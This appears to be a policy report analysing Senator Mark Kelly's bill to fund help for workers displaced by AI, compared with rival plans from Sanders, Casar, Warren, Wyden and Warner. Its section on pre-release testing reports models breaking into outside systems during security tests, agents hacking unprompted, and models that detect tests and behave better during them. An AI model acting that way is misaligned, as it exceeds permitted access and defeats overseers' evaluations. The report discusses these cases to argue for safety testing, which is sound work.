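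Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined results from 94 samples of workers and found no sign that monitoring improved performance, though it slightly increased stress. Monitoring can still work well for a specific problem. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 percent, apparently because servers put more effort into selling.

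A broad ban would therefore give up some benefits. Requiring employers to disclose monitoring and have a person decide on each firing would be cheaper and leave them more freedom. A busy manager might still approve whatever the software recommends, but letting workers see the data and respond to it before the decision would reduce that risk.

### Earlier notice of layoffs

Kelly also wants displaced workers to get earlier notice. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 already requires companies with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of some layoffs. It applies when a company closes a site, or a whole unit within one, and at least 50 people lose their jobs. It also applies to other layoffs at a single site if they affect at least 500 people, or at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the staff there.

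| What the company does | Does federal law require notice? |
|---|---|
| Lays off 310 of 900 people at an office | Yes, more than a third |
| Lays off 290 of 900, spread across departments | No, less than a third |
| Closes a 60-person call center within that office | Yes, if it counts as a separate unit |
| Lays off 40 people at each of ten offices | No, fewer than 50 at each site |
| Stops replacing people who leave | No, because it lays nobody off |

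AI may well eliminate some jobs in many departments rather than close a few departments entirely, and a company can often make such scattered cuts without giving notice. Counting layoffs across the whole company would close much of this gap. Enforcement is also weak, because workers have to sue and can recover at most 60 days of pay and benefits. New York requires 90 days' notice and covers employers with as few as 50 full-time workers in the state.

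More notice seems to help. In Sweden, Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues compared workers just above and below an age at which many became entitled to longer notice. Those with more notice found better-paid jobs but produced less before leaving their old ones.

Employers add that an early announcement can alarm customers and lenders, or drive away people the company wants to keep. The WARN Act partly deals with this by allowing shorter notice in an unforeseeable crisis or when a struggling company is seeking money to stay open. Adopting an AI system is rarely that kind of emergency. An employer that wants people to leave at once could pay them for the notice period, which would cost about $13,000 for someone who earns $1,500 a week.

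Notice rules also don't require anyone to prove that AI caused the layoff. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a research paper from Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI's effects is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That argument is particularly strong for notice, which is useful whatever caused the layoff.

### Making employers report AI layoffs

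Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Mark Warner (D-Virginia) want employers to report AI's effects on their workforce every quarter. The reports would include positions left unfilled because of automation, and the Labor Department would publish summaries, according to Particle News' *Hawley, Warner Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Track AI's Workforce Effects Quarterly*. Counting unfilled positions is sensible, since the evidence points more to reduced hiring than to layoffs.

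But an honest employer may not know how many layoffs to report. Suppose a company has 100 people answering customers' questions. Falling sales reduce the number of questions by 20 percent, and a new AI system handles 40 percent of the rest. The company now needs 48 people and lays off 52. Without AI it would have laid off 20, so AI seems to account for 32 of the layoffs. If sales had not fallen, AI alone would have led to 40. Under the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would track layoffs where AI was a "substantial factor", the company might report all 52.

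Employers also have reasons to understate AI's role in layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing layoff notices whether automation or AI played a part. For most of the first year, no employer ticked the box. AI may have had nothing to do with those layoffs, but a company that expects bad publicity has little reason to say yes.

It would be better to ask employers for facts they can check, such as when they began using AI and for which jobs, and leave the question of cause to statisticians. Kelly's own AI DATA Act is closer to this approach because it relies on federal surveys. Survey answers are normally confidential, which makes it easier for employers to answer honestly. Employers, especially small ones, would complain about the paperwork, but a survey needs only a sample of them.

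### Testing models before release

Kelly suggests requiring trusted bodies, including government agencies paid through the fund, to red-team new models for misuse before release. In red-teaming, specialists test a model's safeguards by trying to make it do something harmful, such as write working malware. They can also compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, to see how much danger the model adds.

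The best reason to involve government is that it has information companies don't. A company can't easily judge whether its model gives useful advice on nuclear weapons, because the correct answers are secret, but the national laboratories, which Kelly mentions, can. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but only with the developers' consent.

Kelly leaves out the hardest parts: which models need testing, what counts as a pass, and who could stop the release of a model that fails. His focus on misuse also looks dated. By September 2026, Roll Call was describing public concern about AI agents that hacked without being asked to. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. To prevent such break-ins, a rule would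 have to cover how developers test and use models internally, as well as how they release them.

Even a generous safety-testing budget of $200 million a year would be less than 1 percent of the fund's initial $30 billion. The bill doesn't list safety testing among the uses for the money, but a determined official might stretch the aim of "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence" to cover it.

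### What Kelly said about safety in 2026

According to MeriTalk's *Kelly Urges Congress to Act on AI Regulation*, Kelly said at Brookings in March that Congress must help decide how the country regulates AI. He offered his roadmap as a possible starting point but still put workers first.

Kelly was sharper in a Substack essay later excerpted in Senator Mark Kelly's *READ*. President Trump had abandoned an executive order that, according to press reports, would have set up a voluntary process for agencies to evaluate some of the most advanced models before release. Kelly wrote that the order didn't go "nearly far enough" and attacked Trump for dropping even that after technology executives objected. Drawing on his time in the Navy and at NASA, he wrote, "You test. You plan. You ask hard questions. You build safeguards." In the excerpts, he doesn't say what he would have required.

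In July, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fable and Mythos are back* that the government had lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models but still had no transparent rules for future releases.

In his floor speech of 22 September, Kelly criticized Trump for calling Americans' fears about AI a hoax and denying the need for new guardrails. He also mocked House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that Congress isn't qualified to write them, according to Blog for Arizona. Johnson is partly right, since few members could design a test for a language model, but Congress can give that work to experts, as it gives the certification of airliners to an agency with engineers.

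"When the master alarm is flashing, you don't write a strongly worded letter," Kelly said. His bill is an odd response by that standard, because it leaves safety concerns for others to address. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* described the roadmap as a plan to manage AI's effects "without directly restricting innovation". That description fits the bill well, but it overlooks the roadmap's idea of mandatory testing.

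### The White House accord

Five days after Kelly introduced the bill, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

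The commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments have since become more specific. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December) reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

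Unlike the testing Kelly proposed, an audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own controls, and a company could follow them perfectly and still release a model that helps people write malware. The company also hires the auditor, who may not want to lose a client. Testers paid from a federal fund wouldn't have that conflict of interest, which is probably the best argument for Kelly's proposal.

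The accord already exists, though, and Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering making it binding. In Congress, a Republican draft described in Representative Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* includes rules for developers of the most advanced models and defines a role for independent verification organizations.

### Objections to mandatory testing

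Developers' most obvious objection is delay. A company that waits two months for approval may lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't have to. Testers could reduce the delay by starting before training ends, and the law could set a deadline after which the company may release the model anyway. The agency would need enough staff to meet that deadline, or dangerous models would go out untested. Delay is easiest to justify for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back if testers later find a problem.

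The cost of safety testing matters more for small companies. Congress could exempt models below a certain level of capability, but someone would have to measure each model's capability. The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure, but as training methods improve, developers can train a dangerous model with less of it.

A test written into law can also go out of date within months. Some models can detect tests and may behave better during them than in real use. So Congress should probably set the aim and let an agency change the tests, even though an administration could use the added discretion to punish a company it dislikes. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would limit that danger. The episode with Anthropic's models suggests the danger exists even without a testing law.

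### War, children, crime and elections

The roadmap ends its safety section with questions, and existing law partly answers some of them. On war, Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defense secretary can change it without Congress. Kelly sits on the Armed Services Committee and could propose putting a version of it into law.

A 1998 federal law restricts collecting data from children under 13 but does little about what a chatbot tells a teenager. Kelly cites news reports about a suicidal teenager who confided in ChatGPT and about Meta rules that let chatbots have "sensual" chats with children. Age checks would help keep children away from such products, but adults would also have to prove their age, often by giving a company more personal data.

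Kelly asks who should be accountable when AI causes real harm. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so the open question there is how much the developer should have done to prevent it. Holding developers liable would give them a reason to be careful without a government test, but victims would already have been harmed by the time it applied, and a small developer might not be able to pay damages.

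Elections are the hardest area to regulate because the First Amendment protects political speech, including much false speech. The Reason Foundation recounts that a federal judge blocked a California law against election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), writing that most of it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". Narrower rules are more likely to survive in court. After a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay home in 2024, federal regulators ruled that existing limits on robocalls also cover AI-generated voices.

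## Rival bills, supporters, opponents and prospects in Congress

Kelly's bill is one of at least six plans from Democrats and their allies to make the AI industry help pay for its effects on workers. The plans differ in what they would tax and how they would spend the money. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would give the public a 50% stake in each large AI company. Republicans are warier of new taxes, though President Trump likes the idea of a public stake.

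### Five rivals to Kelly's bill

| Sponsor | Who pays | In what form | Who benefits | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | The largest technology companies | Taxes on advertising revenue, AI usage and excess profits | Laid-off workers, people entering service jobs, entrepreneurs | A council oversees the fund |
| Sanders | Companies with over $200 million a year from AI, its hardware or robotics | New shares equal to half the company | Everyone, through payments and public services | A federal commission votes the shares |
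| Casar | Developers and sellers of large AI models | A tax on tokens or sales that rises with unemployment | People hired for public-interest jobs | A new Labor Department agency awards grants |
| Warren | Data centers, the wealthy and corporations | Taxes on energy use and wealth, and a corporate minimum tax | The public, through health care, jobs and education | Congress |
| Wyden | Data center owners | Changed tax treatment and an excise tax | Displaced workers, among others | Congress |
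| Warner | Owners of AI data centers | Slower tax deductions for five years | Workers, and employers that retain or retrain them | A board of employers, labor and government |

Representative Greg Casar's bill is the closest to Kelly's, since both tax AI use and spend the money on work. A company would initially pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of its AI sales, whichever is more, according to PRIA's bill-tracker summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. For example, a company would owe $200 million if its models processed tokens worth $10 billion a year but it sold only $6 billion of AI services and gave the rest away in a free chatbot. The token formula gives $200 million, while the sales formula gives $180 million. Both formulas use dollars, which avoids the odd results of Kelly's charge per kilobyte, but someone would have to set a value for the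 tokens given away.

Representative Casar also addresses free, downloadable models, which companies could use to easily avoid a usage tax. According to his *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that runs one would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. But an employer could claim it adopted the model to answer customers faster, and the government would have trouble proving otherwise.

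The money would create jobs in fields such as child care, housing and local news. Each job would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, good health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. The tax wouldn't pay for many jobs like that. A 3% tax on $100 billion in AI sales would raise $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each.

Casar's tax rate depends on a measure of unemployment that also counts people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work, but not a graduate who hoped to become an analyst but works in a café. If AI mainly keeps young people out of office jobs, the tax rate might barely change.

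The other three plans focus on data centers. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wants to tax the energy they use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Energy is easy to meter, and taxing it would encourage companies to waste less. But the tax would also fall on data centers that store photos or run payrolls, unless the law exempted them. Senator Ron Wyden would change how the tax code treats AI data centers and add an excise tax, with some of the revenue going to displaced workers, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

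Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* would raise money without a new tax. For five years, it would bar companies from deducting the full cost of equipment in AI data centers in the year they bought it. The extra revenue would go to a National Workforce Transition Fund.

Most of that revenue would come from collecting the same tax earlier. Suppose a company buys $40 billion of servers and pays the 21 percent corporate rate. Deducting the full cost at once saves it $8.4 billion in tax that year, while spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves it $1.68 billion a year. Spreading the deduction gives the Treasury $6.72 billion more in the first year and $1.68 billion less in each of the next four, so its only net gain is interest. That may be acceptable for a temporary fund, but Warner's plan wouldn't provide the lasting source of income Kelly wants. Warner's framework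 does include mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, an idea that appears in Kelly's roadmap but not in his bill.

### Taxing the companies or owning part of them

Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require a company to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. The fund would receive the same proportion of every class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control through special voting stock. A seven-member commission would control the fund's votes and choose directors for each company.

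Owning shares in a company and taxing its profits can have similar financial effects. If a company pays out $10 billion in profit, its private owners keep $5 billion whether the government owns half the shares or taxes the payout at 50 percent.

The case for ownership is strongest if a few companies end up with most of the gains from AI. An owner of half the shares gets half of any payout, however large, and nobody has to define a normal profit. Companies also can't escape the public's share by moving profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, because the public owns half of the parent. Sanders also argues, as Kelly did on the Senate floor, that AI draws its value from humanity's collective work, which suits a fund that pays everyone.

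Taxes bring in money sooner, since two of Kelly's three taxes don't depend on AI profits, and laid-off workers need the money right away. Congress can also lower a tax rate fairly easily if it proves too high, whereas returning half of a company to its former owners would be complicated.

The dividend in Sanders's plan may also be hard to deliver. He estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion in shares. Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 for each American. But paying everyone that much would leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

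Sanders said the fund's money would come from shareholder dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For the fund to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay private shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion. S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Nvidia paid four cents a share in 2025, roughly 0.02 percent of its share price.

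Supporters of the plan point to Alaska, whose oil fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025 and holds more than $89 billion, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. That is about $120,000 per Alaskan, compared with about $20,000 per American in Sanders's fund. Alaska also built its fund from oil revenue that already belonged to the state, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

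Sanders calls his tax a one-time tax, but the bill repeats it whenever a company issues more shares. If a company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center, it must give the fund an equal number of shares for free, so the fund gets half of whatever the $10 billion produces. The data center would have to be worth $20 billion for the existing private shareholders to break even. A company could avoid this by borrowing or using its profits, but young AI companies have little profit and depend heavily on selling shares. This seems a more serious flaw than the initial 50 percent, because it would discourage new investment year after year.

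The bill also covers far more than chatbot developers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (the payment would actually be yearly) lists Nvidia, Tesla and Dell among the companies affected. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI operations within 90 days, though large corporate breakups usually take a year or more.

The main advantage of Sanders's plan over a tax is public control. He wants the public to be able to block AI projects that would cause widespread job loss, and directors chosen by the commission could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. Reason objects that companies run this way might not earn enough to pay the dividends. Sanders could reasonably accept smaller dividends in exchange for safer AI, but then he shouldn't count on $1,000 a person.

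DeHaven mainly worries that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," he writes. If a safety agency delayed a model for two months, the public fund would lose money too. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want public investment partly as insurance against regulation.

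A president might also gain control of the commission. The president could remove members only for neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court might not uphold that limit. Without it, a president could replace the commissioners and direct half the votes at every large AI company. People who trust one president with that power might not trust a later one with it.

Taxes are the better tool for Kelly's purpose, which is to pay for benefits and training soon. Congress could later add a small non-voting stake in AI companies, which would give the public some of the gains if the companies became enormously profitable and avoid most of the problems of government control.

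### Plans without a new tax on AI

Some lawmakers would rather pay employers to train people. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have proposed a tax credit for 30 percent of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year. A company would have to spend about $8,300 a year on an employee's training to get the full amount. The credit would help people who already have jobs, but not graduates looking for their first one. Taxpayers in general would cover the cost.

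The White House has sent mixed signals. In July 2025 Trump announced "a worker-first AI agenda" (Washington Examiner, *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents 'AI for America' roadmap*), but his policies also promote rapid construction of data centers. In June 2026 he told reporters that he wanted to make Americans partners in the AI industry, saying "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash (Morales, 2026, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Pre-distribution means giving people a share of the assets that produce wealth, so that they depend less on government payments later.

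In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government. That August, the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Trump is in some ways closer to Sanders on ownership than Kelly is, although Trump has talked about negotiating with companies and Sanders would compel them.

The most detailed plan with Republican involvement came in December 2026 from a task force run by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Warner and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, co-chair the task force, according to SCSP's *AI & the Future of Work*. The task force found that AI had not caused mass unemployment and that the evidence on entry-level hiring was mixed.

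The task force's proposed programs look a lot like Kelly's. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) lists paid residencies for beginners, changes to unemployment insurance, special help for workers affected by AI and even an AI Prosperity Fund. The fund's money could come from existing workforce programs, the AI industry or other government revenue, but the task force doesn't choose among them or name an amount. Kelly complained in 2025 that most AI roadmaps avoid the question of funding, and the task force's roadmap does too.

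Rounds's views may explain why the task force left the question open. He told Roll Call in June, "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." He and Kelly might agree on many of the programs, but probably not on who should pay for them.

The task force differs from Kelly on timing, though. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* recommends setting measurable thresholds in advance and expanding help for workers when the labor market crosses them. This would avoid a real risk with Kelly's fund, which could collect money for a problem that never arrives. But thresholds based on total unemployment could miss the same graduates as Casar's tax rate, so they should include entry-level hiring.

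### Who supports the bill, and why

Kelly's published endorsements come mostly from unions, Arizona officials and people who worked for Democratic presidents. Jon Shirley, who was president of Microsoft until 1990, argues that companies bringing AI into the economy "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause". He no longer speaks for Microsoft, which might owe a lot under the bill.

Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who runs the training group RAISE US, argues that the country has left workers behind before and can't win the global AI competition if it does that again. She also leads a bipartisan commission with Paul Ryan, the Republican former House speaker, according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*. The commission hopes to influence presidential platforms, so it might find Republican support for some of Kelly's programs.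 Raimondo's endorsement doesn't commit the other members, however.

The unions want workers to have training, good jobs and a say in how employers use AI. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters likes the bill's support for people whose jobs are changing. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers likes that a tax on big technology companies would go directly to workers and communities. Unions also have their own interest in the bill, and a Teamsters local in Arizona predicts that with it "unions will continue to thrive for generations to come".

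Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, is unusual in praising the design of the taxes as well as the programs. Two other policy experts are more restrained, and neither says that this is the right way to tax AI. Bharat Ramamurti, an economic official under President Biden, says the bill has "many good ideas". In a statement from Senator Mark Kelly's office, Erika McEntarfer, whom Trump dismissed as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, welcomes policies to reduce AI's harm to workers.

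### Industry, conservatives and critics on the left

Some technology leaders support taxing AI in principle. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that the extreme inequality he expects from AI would justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". He warns billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Bill Gates has called for taxes on AI tokens and robots. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth.

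However, a company loses nothing by supporting a tax in general. Amodei has also suggested raising the tax on capital gains, which would spread the cost among investors in every industry. A few weeks before Kelly introduced his bill, Osmonbekov reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had not answered Fortune's questions about whether they supported the AI taxes and public ownership plans in Congress. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he once feared looked less likely, which weakens the case for acting quickly.

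One of Kelly's three taxes is on digital advertising. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups NetChoice and CCIA sued Maryland over its state version of such a tax. They would very likely oppose a national one, which would cost their members far more.

The technology industry could also influence the debate by spending on elections. Sanders says AI companies' ability to spend against their opponents makes it harder to negotiate with their executives. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Lawmakers thinking of co-sponsoring Kelly's bill would probably take this spending into account.

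Tax specialists have raised calmer objections to taxing AI in general. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation argues that the worst predictions about jobs haven't come true, so Congress should stick to reforms that make sense whatever AI does. Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center thinks the AI taxes make sense if AI is the biggest technological disruption since the World Wide Web, but says nobody knows yet whether it will be. Kelly's supporters can reply that a fund takes years to set up, which is a good argument for passing the law early but a weaker one for collecting the full tax from the start.

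Republicans aren't united against a tax on AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push for one "not bad" and said Congress should look for other ways to make the companies serve the public. But he didn't endorse a particular bill, and his main concerns were giving workers a say and protecting towns from data centers.

The rival plans from the left amount to a criticism of Kelly's. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI, which a tax would not provide. Casar would create jobs directly, while much of Kelly's money would support people as they searched for work or trained for jobs that might not exist. Warren would also tax large fortunes, including those unrelated to AI. Kelly could answer Sanders that safety laws can stop a dangerous product without public ownership, but his bill contains no safety provisions.

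### Polls

*The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors* (Collins, 2026) reports a poll in which about 69 percent of Americans backed Sanders's idea of putting half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. The result deserves some caution because it isn't clear who paid for the poll. A sponsor who wants a high number can ask about sharing AI's wealth without mentioning how the plan might affect people's retirement savings.

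For comparison, the Pew Research Center, which pays for its own surveys, found in 2025 that 63 percent of Americans wanted higher taxes on large businesses. Taking half of a company's stock is probably not more popular than raising its taxes. More likely, people haven't thought much about public ownership and are expressing a general wish for technology companies to share their gains.

Neither poll measures support for Kelly's taxes. A useful question about the AI usage tax would mention that it might make chatbot subscriptions more expensive, which would probably reduce support.

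### The path through Congress

Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had any co-sponsors when it was introduced. Casar's had two, and a third joined two weeks later. New bills often have no co-sponsors, but the lack of them also reflects division among Democrats, who have not settled on one plan for AI's economic effects, as Roll Call noted in September.

The Senate sends tax bills to its Finance Committee. Sanders's bill went there on the day he introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), and Kelly's belongs there too because it would create three taxes. The committee's chair, a Republican in this Congress, decides whether a bill gets a vote. Sanders, Warren, Warner and Wyden, the senior Democrat, sit on the committee. Kelly does not, so even a committee sympathetic to his bill might prefer one from a member.

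The Constitution adds another obstacle by requiring bills for raising revenue to start in the House. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't cover a law that raises money for a particular program rather than for the government in general. Kelly could argue that this exception covers his fund. But the House enforces the rule more strictly than the courts do, and it regularly returns Senate bills that contain taxes.

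To get around this, a House member could introduce the same bill, or the Senate could replace the text of a tax bill that the House has already passed. The Senate did this with the Affordable Care Act, which began as a House bill about tax credits for military homebuyers. Kelly could also work with Casar, whose bill is already before several House committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). A combined bill could pay for Kelly's programs with Casar's tax on the dollar value of AI sales. That would fix the worst part of Kelly's usage tax.

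Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Congress can pass taxes and mandatory spending with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, as Democrats did in 2021 when they extended pandemic unemployment benefits. Kelly's proposed taxes and higher benefits could probably qualify. Rules with little effect on the budget, such as who sits on the council, might have to be dropped.

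Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections gives the party more influence over which proposals get attention, but Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. He has attacked other countries for taxing American technology companies, so he is unlikely to sign Kelly's advertising tax. He might accept a public stake in AI companies, or a proposal for better data on jobs, which already has Republican sponsors. Kelly promised in March that his legislation wouldn't be a "messaging bill", but it may have little effect beyond messaging until there is a new president.

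The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed expire with it. Kelly would then have to reintroduce his bill under a new number. His Senate term runs until January 2029, so he has one more full Congress to find co-sponsors and a partner in the House.
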